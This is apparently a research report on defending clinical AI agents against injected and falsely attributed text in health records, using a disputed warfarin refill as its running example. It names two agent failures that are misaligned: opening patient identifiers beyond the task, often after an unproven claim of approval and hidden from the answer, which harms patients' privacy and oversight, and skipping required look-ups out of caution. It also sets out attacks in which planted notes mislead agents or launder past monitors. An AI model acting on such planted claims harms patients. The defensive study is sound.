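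The comparison also blocks some legitimate copying. The researchers ran 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and AGATE issued eight denials across six of them. Five denials involved legitimate reuse of content, two came from confusing files with similar names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result, so six in 11 isn't a failure rate. It is still a bad sign for health records, where most text is reused. In the San Francisco study of hospital notes, clinicians had typed only 18% of the text. To use AGATE, a clinic would have to specify which sources text may be copied from and into which fields.

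### Missing tests

Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in these systems rests mostly on tests against fixed sets of attacks. Defences inside the prompt also looked strong in such tests until attackers adapted to them. The researchers, who work for a company that builds security tools of this type, ran their own adaptive test of Progent with a small Qwen model, and the results were mildly encouraging. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%. A version of the attack disguised as a necessary, pre-approved step succeeded 2.6% of the time, but the disguise may have made the attack weaker. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

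Nobody seems to have published a test of CaMeL, FIDES, Kairos or AGATE on health records, real or synthetic. The closest work is Kearns's experiment, which used fictional hospital visits and limited each agent's tools but didn't track labels. He concludes that safety controls belong in the software that coordinates the agents, because developers shouldn't expect the models to spot injected data. That supports enforcing controls outside the model, but his results can't show how many refills a label check would block in a working clinic.

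### A medical design with a trusted database

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their design patterns to ten imagined products, including a diagnosis chatbot. The patient describes symptoms, and the chatbot searches a database. If it finds no suitable answer, it asks a doctor, then explains the doctor's diagnosis to the patient. Because the patient's message could distort this explanation, they propose deleting it before the model processes the answer, leaving only the model's own summary of the symptoms.

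This is a sensible design for that product, but it depends on a stated assumption: "The database and doctor are assumed to be trusted." A database of reviewed medical articles might deserve that trust. But a patient's record is also a database, and it contains the patient's earlier messages, scanned letters from strangers and summaries of both. Deleting today's message from the model's input does not remove the one a nurse filed in the record last month.

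The same assumption can enter a working system through its settings. In FIDES, the example of a trusted source is a search of a corporate database. If a hospital's developers label the record system that way, the scanned letter gets the same label as the clinic's own note, and every later check relies on that wrong label, even if the check itself works correctly. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specified how to assign labels. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer for a clinic, although it would block more work.

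### Labels spread through a chart quickly

Suppose a tenth of the documents in a chart are third-party text, and an agent reads 20 documents at random. The chance that it reads at least one third-party document is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

So the agent would get an outsider's label in 88% of such tasks, even though staff wrote 90% of the chart. To bring the chance below 10%, no more than about one document in 190 could come from outside. Agents don't choose documents at random, and the real share of third-party text varies between patients. But an agent that answers portal messages starts every task with third-party text, so it would get an outsider's label every time.

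Instead of only a level, the label could list everyone who could have written part of an item. Costa and colleagues describe a version that does this and merges the lists when items are combined. The warfarin summary's label would then list the clinic's doctor, the patient, the outside hospital and whoever sent the letter. This would be more useful to an investigator, but it still wouldn't show which of them supplied the dose.

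Another remedy is to estimate which inputs influenced an answer, then regenerate the answer from those inputs alone. The new answer carries only those inputs' labels. Costa and colleagues mention this method but left it out of FIDES for simplicity.

The map-reduce design described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is more promising for doses. A separate model reads each document and returns an answer in a fixed format, and ordinary software combines the answers. In their example, each model reports only whether a file is an invoice. In the warfarin chart, each could return a dose and a date, and the software would list 5 mg from the clinic's note and 7.5 mg from the portal message. A forged letter could misstate only its own dose, and each number would keep its source because no model had blended the texts. However, a model reading one document can't use the other documents to interpret it,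 for example when a letter says only to "continue as before".

### Summaries can launder a label

The Doctronic test showed that a false dose can gain authority when software saves an agent's summary and reads it back later. If the record system labels the summary as staff text, the next agent will trust the patient's 7.5 mg figure as much as the clinic's own note.

Hempel and colleagues prevent this with an inheritance rule. Any location the agent writes to takes the merged labels of everything the agent had read before writing:

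L(summary) = min of L(*x*) over every item *x* the agent had read

If the agent had read the unconfirmed letter, the summary gets level 0 regardless of which account saved it, and so does any later text based on it. AGATE instead saves an agent's changes to its memory files as a draft, which a person must approve before it replaces the original. This covers changes made with AGATE's supported writing tools, but changes made to the same file through a system command would need a separate control.

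Inheritance makes the spread of outsiders' labels much worse. If 10% of the original documents in a chart have an outsider's label and each summary draws on 20 of them at random, 88% of summaries will inherit that label. An agent that reads three such summaries, each based on its own random 20, has a 99.8% chance of reading at least one with that label. After a year of automatic summaries, hardly anything the software wrote would be trusted enough to support a refill.

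Somebody therefore has to be able to raise a label. A doctor who has checked the warfarin dose with the cardiologist by phone can properly raise that dose's label to level 2. But if the software treats a signature on the whole summary as endorsement, it will also raise the label on every other sentence, including those the doctor never checked. The endorsement needs to cover only the dose and stay with it when the record moves to another hospital, whose software may not keep labels.

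### Following influence through a paraphrase

Exact matching fails once a model rewords its sources, and inheritance avoids this problem only by treating everything the agent read as a source. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool meant to be more precise. It searches the log of a finished run for the untrusted sources that influenced each important action, starting with the checks that need the least computation. Applied to the portal message, the checks would work as follows.

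| Check | What it would look for |
|---|---|
| Marker | A unique code, which NeuroTaint had added to the message, reappearing in the refill |
| Shared characters | Characters from the message that appear in the refill in the same order |
| Similar meaning | A reworded version, such as "dose recently increased to 7.5 mg" |
| Similar part | A match with a few sentences of a long letter, when the letter as a whole is about something else |
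| Changed decision | Whether the agent would still have ordered 7.5 mg if the message had contained nothing relevant |

To measure shared characters, NeuroTaint finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both texts and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more usually counts as a match. In the last check, a language model compares the real history with a version in which a neutral sentence replaces the suspect text, and judges whether the action would still have happened. This check is meant for cases where the source changed the agent's decision but none of its words were carried over.

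The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and half of the scenarios involved real influence. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block actions and treats any path from an untrusted source to an action as suspicious. But the results do show that such a path is weak evidence of what actually influenced the agent.

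Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses came from repeated paraphrasing or from text the agent had stored and retrieved later. A patient's claim that passes through a nurse's reply, a doctor's note and an AI summary is both paraphrased repeatedly and stored and retrieved. Most of the false alarms involved text that was only on the same topic, or facts the model could have known anyway. Same-topic false alarms could be a serious problem in a chart, where a dozen documents may mention warfarin. The checks might link a refill to both "warfarin 5 mg daily" and "warfarin 7.5 mg daily" because the two are so similar in wording and meaning.

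NeuroTaint audits an agent's work after the agent has finished, so it doesn't block anything. Because the audit takes about a quarter of a second per unit of work, a clinic that queues refills for a doctor could perhaps run it before the doctor signs, though Cai and colleagues didn't test that use.

Even a perfect trace would answer only part of the doctor's question. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. The portal message may have caused the agent to choose 7.5 mg, but only the cardiologist's order could justify that dose. None of the agent benchmarks catalogued in the paper tests the whole chain from source to justified action.

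### A blocked action and a false summary

Information flow control governs an agent's actions, but a false summary can cause harm without any forbidden action. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's creators explicitly excluded attacks that only change text. Hempel and colleagues also exclude harm from the agent's written answer. In FIDES, a planted email could make the isolated model produce an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person after passing every check. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could require the summary itself to be trusted. In a clinic, that policy would block any summary that included an outside record.

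This gap is large because summaries and drafts are most of what clinical agents produce. It also offers a way around the monitor. Suppose the summary includes a planted claim that the cardiologist recently raised the warfarin dose to 7.5 mg, and the doctor believes it and asks the agent to prepare that refill. The dose is now part of a staff request, which has level 2, so the monitor correctly lets it through.

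The software could print the label on the summary to warn doctors that the summary contains unconfirmed text. If the label appeared on 88% of summaries, doctors would soon stop reading it. Showing the source beside the dose would be more useful, but the doctor would still have to find out whether the source was right.

Having a second agent review the summary doesn't solve the problem if both agents read the same chart. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of medical systems in which several agents discuss a case, notes that text planted in the record reaches all of them at once. Its defence checks each clinical judgment in the record against the patient's findings, regardless of who wrote it. Only unsupported judgments are removed, because true ones help the agents decide.

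## How can an agent handle a false statement that gives no instruction?

A sentence such as "the specialist team agreed on 7.5 mg" contains no command, so training a model to ignore planted commands doesn't help. A clinic can't filter such sentences out either, because they look like ordinary charting and most of them are true. The agent has to check the statement against the rest of the record or against a source that the statement's author couldn't have influenced. If neither check settles whether the statement is true, the agent can still report it and say who made it.

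### One planted note and a team of agents

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner tested false statements that give no instruction in *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026). They used 591 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the American medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers several answers. At the end of each description, they added a passage supporting a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of their eight passages gave the model orders, while the other six only argued for the answer, for example by citing an invented study or imitating an alert from hospital software. An attack succeeded if a system that had originally answered correctly switched to the attacker's answer.

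The researchers tested single models and two multi-agent systems. MDAgents rates the difficulty of the case and assigns it to one agent or a team. In MedAgents, AI specialists discuss the case and vote until they agree. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the system's accuracy without an attack.

| System | No defence | Delimiters | PromptArmor | Meta-SecAlign | Check against the findings |
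|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen | 28.7% / 90.9% | 30.3% / 91.4% | 14.3% / 90.2% | – | 4.1% / 90.5% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% / 89.3% | 27.8% / 90.5% | 15.0% / 90.7% | – | 3.7% / 89.0% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% / 90.4% | 18.4% / 90.9% | 9.9% / 91.2% | – | 4.2% / 90.0% |
| Single Llama | 52.2% / 83.2% | 53.6% / 83.2% | 17.7% / 83.9% | 48.9% / 76.5% | 5.6% / 82.9% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% / 81.4% | 62.0% / 80.2% | 23.9% / 80.4% | 54.7% / 61.9% | 7.4% / 81.2% |

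Using several agents did not reliably protect against the attack because they all read the same passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most of the agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer for about a fifth of records when there was no attack and almost two-thirds when there was one.

PromptArmor, which has a language model find and remove injected text, was the best of the existing defences, but mainly because it caught the commands. Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions in its data, cut the success rate of the bluntest command from 99.6% to 61.8% on the single Llama model. But the success rate rose from 27.4% to 48.4% for a passage that moved smoothly from the case to the wrong answer without giving any command.

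One of the persuasive passages was a short note reporting that a specialist service had reached a consensus. In one case, it changed MDAgents' advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medicine to reassurance. The note still succeeded in 31% of MDAgents cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama under whichever existing defence worked best against it.

### Checking judgments against findings

The same models could usually recognise the planted text as unsupported. When Sakib and colleagues took records in which a model had followed the text and asked it to check that text against the patient's findings, it rejected the text 84–89% of the time. Their defence makes this check a separate step:

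1. A small model labels each sentence as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model reads the judgments and the system's answer. If no judgment supports the answer or rules out an alternative, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgment against the findings and its medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer. Its instructions are to ignore who supposedly made the claim.
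4. Software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

The first step prevents planted text from serving as evidence for itself. Without it, the consensus note succeeded in 33–40% of a 100-case sample, compared with 10% for the full defence.

The defence cut the attack success rate on MedQA to between 4% and 7%, and accuracy without an attack barely changed. It was less effective on MPIB, the benchmark that puts unsafe advice in retrieved documents. There, the rate of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%. PromptArmor flagged none of the texts in that benchmark, because they are persuasive but contain no instructions.

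Most of the remaining failures came from the third step. Among records where the system had followed the planted text, the first step labelled the text as a judgment 97% of the time, the second passed on 96% of those records, and the third rejected the text in 87%. Together, the steps caught roughly

0.97 × 0.96 × 0.87 ≈ 0.81

of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. An attacker who could see the system's answer and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence. Attackers who knew the design but couldn't adjust their text succeeded in 3–14%.

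The defence also deletes true statements that the model can't confirm. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it. This is a serious drawback in medicine, where a specialist's note is most useful when the reader doesn't already know the answer.

The cost is low, at about $2 per 1,000 records. But the first step needs a model call for every sentence, so a chart with years of notes would cost much more to process than an exam question.

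### "Started on 7.5 mg last month"

The defence assumes that the findings are genuine. Its instructions count past medication as a finding and give the example of a patient who started aspirin last month. The sentence "started on warfarin 7.5 mg last month" would therefore probably count as a finding, and the defence would accept it without checking it. The defence could then use it as evidence for "The specialist team agreed on 7.5 mg", which would count as a judgment and go through the check.

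Sakib and colleagues tested an attack that presented a recommendation as a finding, and it succeeded in only 3–5% of cases, but the passage still contained a recommendation that the first step could detect. Their defence is not meant to cover false findings, such as an altered laboratory value, which they say someone has to check at the source.

Exam questions also suit this method better than charts do. An exam question includes enough findings to work out the right answer, so a model with enough medical knowledge can reject a wrong one. A cardiologist's order often can't be worked out from the rest of the chart, because the cardiologist may have acted on a test that the clinic never received. A checker that required support from the findings could delete a genuine order for 7.5 mg, while one that accepted any plausible dose would let a false one through. Plausible doses are also a worry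 because, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a source's error more readily when it matches an answer they already rate as likely.

### Who seems to have made the claim

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, measured how much a false claim's apparent author affects models' answers. They added one false sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions and tested 11 model configurations, all but one from the first half of 2026. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the false sentence overturned 51.5% of previously correct answers.

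When the sentence appeared to be a patient's belief, it overturned 18.5% of the right answers. The rate was 69.5% when it appeared to come from a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure, and 65.2% when it had no stated source. Forging an authoritative source therefore made a false claim only slightly more effective than giving no source.

Warning the models that added context might be false cut the false context's success rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Web search cut it much more for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 81.5% to 16.1% on one set of hard questions. But an agent can't use web search to check what a particular patient's cardiologist ordered.

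A panel of clinicians and clinical students reviewed 89 answers and judged that 34 were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. The sample had a larger share of wrong answers than the full benchmark, so it shows how dangerous answers that rely on a false claim can be but doesn't measure how common they are.

The statement "The team agreed on 7.5 mg" offers no evidence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used 8,627 of the same questions to compare invented clinical evidence with a bare assertion that a wrong answer was right. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time with the evidence and 49% of the time with the assertion. In a subset of 1,153 questions, its written answer didn't mention the assertion 87% of the time, so a doctor reading the answer often couldn't have told what had influenced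 it.

When the assertion came from the patient, it made GPT-5.4 only about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer, compared with 71 points when it came from an authority. Discounting what patients say protects against false claims, but it could also lead an agent to dismiss the warfarin patient when the cardiologist really did raise the dose.

### The neighbour's nephew

A true statement can mislead an agent if it is about somebody else. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, used AI programs to rewrite medical prompts in ways that might make models fail. In one example, OpenAI's o3 had to turn a short account of a child's ear infection into a clinical note. The rewritten account mentioned that a neighbour's nephew had been vomiting and had pus draining from his ear. The model's note correctly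 attributed these symptoms to the nephew but also said the parent denied them in the child, although the parent had not said whether the child had them.

In another example, a user in northern Norway asked about a daily dose of vitamin D. The rewritten question mentioned a coworker's aunt with sarcoidosis, a disease that can make vitamin D supplements dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the original question by calling the dose plausible and recommending a doctor's visit. After the rewrite, it told the user in bold not to start the dose without seeing a doctor, giving the aunt's illness as its main reason.

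A third example closely resembles the warfarin message. A user taking 22 units of insulin glargine a day wrote that an endocrinologist had approved splitting the dose in two. Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that this "absolutely makes sense" and that the endocrinologist was tailoring the treatment to the user's needs. The benchmark counts advice to split the dose as an error, which is debatable, since some clinicians recommend it. More relevant here, the model had only the user's word that an endocrinologist had said anything.

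Six leading models of the time failed an average of 76% of these open-ended tests. Pan and colleagues aimed each rewrite at something the model had previously done correctly, and some rewrites contained impossible measurements instead of stories about other people. The rate therefore doesn't predict how often an agent would confuse people in an ordinary chart. But charts contain family histories and messages from relatives, so agents will often read about people other than the patient.

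### Corroborating the warfarin dose

Hospital pharmacists handle doubtful medication histories by comparing sources. *Medicines Reconciliation in the Emergency Department* reports that pharmacists at Hvidovre Hospital in Denmark consulted at least one source for what doctors had prescribed, such as the patient's GP, and at least one for what the patient had obtained, such as purchase records or an interview with the patient. The Taiwanese hospital in *Impact of integrated medication management program on medication errors* checked the patient's account against three months of prescription records from the national insurer.

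*Impact of pharmacy-led medication reconciliation on admission to internal medicine service*, a study of two Lebanese hospitals, calls it crucial to consult at least one source other than the patient. An agent could follow the same rule for warfarin. The relevant blood test gives an INR, a number that rises as blood clots more slowly.

| Source | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
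| Pharmacy's dispensing record | Which tablets the patient collected, and when | Whether anyone ordered a higher dose |
| Recent INR results | Whether 5 mg a day was thinning the blood enough | Whether the cardiologist changed the dose |
| Clinic's medication list | The last dose that someone entered | Whether the dose has changed since |
| Call to the cardiologist's office, on a number the clinic already had | Whether the cardiologist ordered 7.5 mg, and for how long | Whether the patient is taking it |

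The dispensing record may show no new prescription even if the dose did rise to 7.5 mg, because the patient can take one and a half 5 mg tablets. Thirty of those tablets last 30 days at the old dose and 20 days at the new one, so a refill request on day 20 would fit the patient's account, but it would equally fit someone who wanted extra tablets.

An INR below the patient's target range would make an increase more plausible, and one within the range would make it less so. Neither result can replace the order itself. An unchanged medication list is also weak evidence against the patient's account. Clinic notes often record starts, stops and changes of treatment that may be missing from the structured list at the same visit, according to *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026).

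Only the call could confirm the order directly. An agent with suitable tools could check the other three sources first and give the staff member making the call the dates and numbers to ask about.

### When two sources are really one

Two sources corroborate each other only if neither copied the other and they didn't both copy a third source. In a chart, the 7.5 mg in both a nurse's note and a doctor's note may come from the same portal message.

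A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the clinic initially considers it equally likely that the cardiologist did or didn't raise the dose. Suppose also that such a message is four times as likely to arrive if the dose really went up. The odds that the patient is right are then 4 to 1, or 80%. If the agent treats the two notes as independent evidence of the same strength, it calculates

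4 × 4 × 4 = 64

or odds of 64 to 1, which is about 98%. But if both notes only repeat the message, they add nothing, and the correct figure is still 80%.

Some models are more likely to accept a false claim when it is repeated. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models false news reports about invented people. The models had no background knowledge to check the claims against, much like an agent reading about one patient's dose. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three identical ones, a difference that could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently.

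*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most models heavily discount exact copies, so the effect of such copies seems to vary by model and task. Reworded copies are the greater concern for health records because doctors shorten each other's notes and AI summaries rephrase them.

Telling the model about the copying doesn't always help. When a note stated that the identical reports were all reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, but phi4 accepted 82%. Metales and colleagues had more success when software removed the copies before the model read anything. Ordinary text matching found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which looked for names that hadn't appeared in the earlier report, caught most of the AI rewrites but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on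 another report. A clinic could avoid this guesswork if its record system stored a link from the nurse's note to the portal message.

A capable model can also recognise that two documents share a source and still treat them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 papers from clinical trials on three medical topics. When they asked which of two papers came from a separate trial, it was right in all ten attempts on each topic. But when asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts on each topic. On two later topics, an instruction to group papers by trial cut this error from four in five attempts to none. Five topics are too few to establish an error rate, but the fix requires only an added instruction. A clinic could likewise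 have its agent group chart entries by original source before weighing them.

### Keeping "the patient reports"

Often the agent will have to write its summary before anyone has reached the cardiologist. Instead of "Warfarin recently increased to 7.5 mg per cardiology", it could write:

> The warfarin dose is unconfirmed. The clinic's note gives 5 mg daily. The patient reported in a December 1 portal message that a cardiologist raised the dose to 7.5 mg. The chart also contains a scanned letter that nobody has checked with the cardiologist's office.

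This version is longer, but it tells the doctor what to find out. It also tells the next agent that reads the summary where the claim came from. In MedMisBench, false claims attributed to patients overturned far fewer correct answers than claims with no stated source. If agents treat charts the way those models treated exam questions, leaving out "the patient reports" could make a false dose much more persuasive.

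The wording should be neutral, such as "the patient reports" rather than "the patient claims," which suggests disbelief. *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of how models respond to false assumptions in patients' questions, acknowledges that doubting what patients report can undermine their trust and autonomy.

The software should take the patient's name from the portal account, not from the text of the message, where anyone can type "per cardiology". The summary should show that the patient wrote the message and attributed the dose to a cardiologist.

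*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the health company Verily that saves what patients say in a separate memory and leaves the clinical record unchanged. A language model compares each new statement with the record and classifies it as consistent with the record, contradicting it, missing from it or clinically irrelevant. The model also takes into account the age of the entries, since an old medication list deserves less trust than a recent one. The system would classify the warfarin message as a contradiction and cite the entry that gives 5 mg.

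The system found 84.4% of the discrepancies that the researchers had built into their tests. The tests combined real coaching conversations with invented clinical scenarios, and no clinician had checked the severity labels. The system did worse when it had to extract the statements from conversation itself, mainly because clinical details were lost in the extraction. For example, a summary could correctly attribute the 7.5 mg warfarin figure to the patient but omit that the cardiologist had ordered that dose for only five days.

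## What should an agent do on the word of a patient or an outside clinic?

An agent that trusts or distrusts the warfarin message as a whole will get part of it wrong. The patient knows best what they want and what they take, but can only report the cardiologist's order second-hand and can't set a dose. The agent should therefore decide how far to rely on each statement by considering what it is about as well as who made it.

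The same applies to other organisations. An outside hospital is the best source on what its own tests found and which drugs it gave the patient. It can recommend a dose, but a clinician at this clinic has to accept the recommendation before it becomes an order. An insurer's letter is authoritative on what the plan will pay for, but it is weak evidence of whether the patient needs the drug.

### A proposed table of permissions

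The table below is a proposal that no standards body has adopted. Each cell gives the most an agent should do on that author's unverified word.

| Action | Clinic's own clinician | Patient, through the portal | Outside clinic, sender confirmed | Document, sender unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the text | Yes | Yes, naming the patient | Yes, naming the clinic | Yes, marked unconfirmed |
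| Summarise it | As the clinic's own record | As "the patient reports" | As the outside clinic's finding or advice | Apart from confirmed facts |
| Draft a reply | Yes | Yes, without confirming a new treatment | Yes, to contact details already on file | Only a query to the supposed sender, at contact details already on file |
| Prepare an order | Yes, for signature | A refill at the dose on file, if nobody disputes it | A suggestion that a clinician must accept first | No |
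| Send data out | To the recipient the clinician names | The patient's own data, to the patient's own account | Only what staff approve for this request | No |
| Change the record | The exact change the clinician approved | Add a labelled entry, overwrite nothing | Add a labelled entry, overwrite nothing | File the document, change nothing else |

A relative with formal access to a patient's account counts as the patient, within the limits of that access. The agent should rely on the account settings to identify such relatives, because models can't reliably do so from a message's wording. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and the adults with access to their records. GPT-4 recognised the adult in 76% of the messages that adults had written. Fewer than 1% of its replies disclosed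 unsolicited confidential information, but one such reply could tell a parent what a teenager had told the doctor in private.

Warnings need a looser rule. If a patient reports a new penicillin allergy, the agent should flag it at once, since a false flag takes up a few minutes of a clinician's time and a missed allergy can kill. If the patient says an old allergy was recorded by mistake, the agent should keep the warning and pass the claim on to a clinician. Someone could abuse this rule by inventing an allergy to block a drug the patient needs, so the flag should go to a clinician and not automatically cancel the order.

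### The warfarin message under these rules

The agent may quote the message and describe the 7.5 mg dose as reported by the patient. Its draft reply should acknowledge the request and ask when the cardiologist made the change, how long it was meant to last and what the patient has taken since. It shouldn't tell the patient which dose to take, because naming either dose would be medical advice based on an unconfirmed fact. Asking these questions early saves time. *Using large language model to guide patients* notes that first messages often lack details the clinician needs, and cites a review of 5 million messages in which about 30% of threads had three or more messages.

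The refill is harder because the patient disputes the dose. The agent should leave the dose blank and attach both figures with their sources. If nobody disputed the dose, the agent could prepare 5 mg for signature.

The agent should also work out how long the doctor has before the patient runs out of tablets. Suppose the patient started a box of thirty 5 mg tablets on November 15 and wrote to the clinic on December 1. The box would last through December 14 at one tablet a day, but only through December 4 if the patient has taken one and a half a day from the start. So the clinic has about three days to reach the cardiologist, or a doctor has to decide whether to prescribe a short supply in the meantime. Until then, the medication list keeps the 5 mg entry, with a separate entry for the patient's report.

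The agent can also draft the query to the cardiologist's office. The query needs the patient's name, date of birth and the question about the dose, and the agent can leave out the rest of the chart.

### Guidance behind the table

Professional guidance supports the rows of the table better than its columns. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), an online guide, distinguishes software that suggests an action from software that carries it out, for example by updating a medication list while a person only nominally supervises. According to the guide, most academic medical centres designed their rules for software that gives advice.

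Goh and colleagues would similarly let a discharge assistant prepare medication changes but require a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or places a referral. They also recommend least privilege, the security principle of giving a program only the functions and data it needs for its job, enforced by a check on each tool call.

In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the Texas association opposes AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool. AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* calls for governance proportionate to a system's intended use and potential harm. That is a reason to set stricter requirements for preparing an order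 than for quoting a message.

The AMA followed with a framework for agents in October. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it addresses which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes another AMA framework on who should answer for failures. Professional and industry groups are writing these documents because there is no federal regulation of such agents, so hospitals can choose whether to follow them.

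The AMA also wants evidence before an agent takes on clinical functions, but there is little. Ardic's November review, *Clinical AI agents* (2026), found mostly technical tests, proofs of concept and conceptual papers, and few studies that followed agents through routine care.

The columns have less direct support. The MedMisBench results favour keeping "the patient reports" in a summary, and Doctronic's refill system may already let patients renew a dose but not change it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a full set of permissions based on who wrote the text makes care safer. A clinic that wanted to try one could first run it alongside its usual process and compare the results.

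### Opening data the task doesn't need

An agent can also exceed its permissions by reading too much, and its answer may not show this. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a post for the record vendors' trade association and a HIMSS physicians' committee, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) argue that health care must govern how an agent reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. A November 2026 experiment provides some numbers to support their argument.

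In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models nine tasks and the records of 100 invented patients. Five of the tasks, such as staging kidney disease, needed only clinical data. The other four, such as looking up an insurance number, needed the patient's identifying details. One tool returned names, addresses, Social Security numbers and other identifiers, which the researchers had replaced with tracer values they could search for in the answers.

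Written instructions reduced unnecessary use of this tool but didn't eliminate it. Across prompts ranging from no written rule to a formal privacy policy, DeepSeek V4 Pro opened identifiers it didn't need in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. With the formal policy alone, their rates were between 1.3% and 6.7%. GPT-5.5 opened unneeded identifiers in about 0.5% of trials with no written rule and in none with a written rule, but in 20.9% when the prompt told it to gather everything. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers it didn't need.

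Much of the unnecessary access followed a claim of approval that anyone could type. When the user said, without proof, that a revised protocol had approved every tool, the three weaker models opened the identifiers in 43–76% of trials, compared with 0.3–1.3% for a plain request. Lee and colleagues didn't test the same words planted in a record.

Under the formal policy, between 48% and 93% of the unnecessary look-ups, depending on the model, were not visible in the answer, so a doctor who reviewed only the answer would have missed them. The extra data didn't clearly make the answers more complete.

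Instructions can also make a model too cautious. When prompted to open identifiers only if strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the look-ups its tasks required. An agent that skips required look-ups might discuss a dose without verifying the caller's date of birth.

The researchers then tried a stricter limit, checking each request before the tool runs. They applied three versions of this check to 5,188 requests that DeepSeek V4 Pro had made under the formal policy.

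| What checks the request | Unneeded look-ups allowed | Needed look-ups blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro itself | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

These results are a best case, because every check used the same criterion the researchers had used to sort the tasks. Still, they suggest that a clinic that knows the type of task doesn't need a second model and can instead leave the identifier tool out of any job that doesn't require it. Lee and colleagues also want a log of each look-up and its purpose, and a recorded way to override a refusal, since people tend to work around a block they can't appeal.

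A real chart is harder to divide up because notes and letters contain names and numbers in free text, so a clinic can't put every identifier behind one tool. The American privacy standard that limits access to the "minimum necessary" exempts treatment, so a hospital that applied it to each look-up would be going beyond the law. Applying it may still be worthwhile. Armitage warns that a successful attack on an agent in general practice could expose the practice's entire database, and an agent confined to one patient's chart couldn't leak the others.

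### Do doctors catch errors in drafts?

In the table, clinicians approve orders and changes, so it matters whether they notice mistakes. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors.

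At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

One of the faulty drafts answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with generic advice about stomach viruses. Only five doctors flagged it, though they could have caught the mistake by comparing the draft with the message. A false warfarin dose in the message would be harder to catch that way, because the draft would match it.

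The test was small, with twenty doctors answering invented patients, and the doctors might have been more careful with real ones. But the researchers suspected that the doctors had relaxed because most drafts were fine, even though more than a fifth were faulty. Planted text would probably be much rarer than those faulty drafts, so doctors would have even less reason to stay alert.

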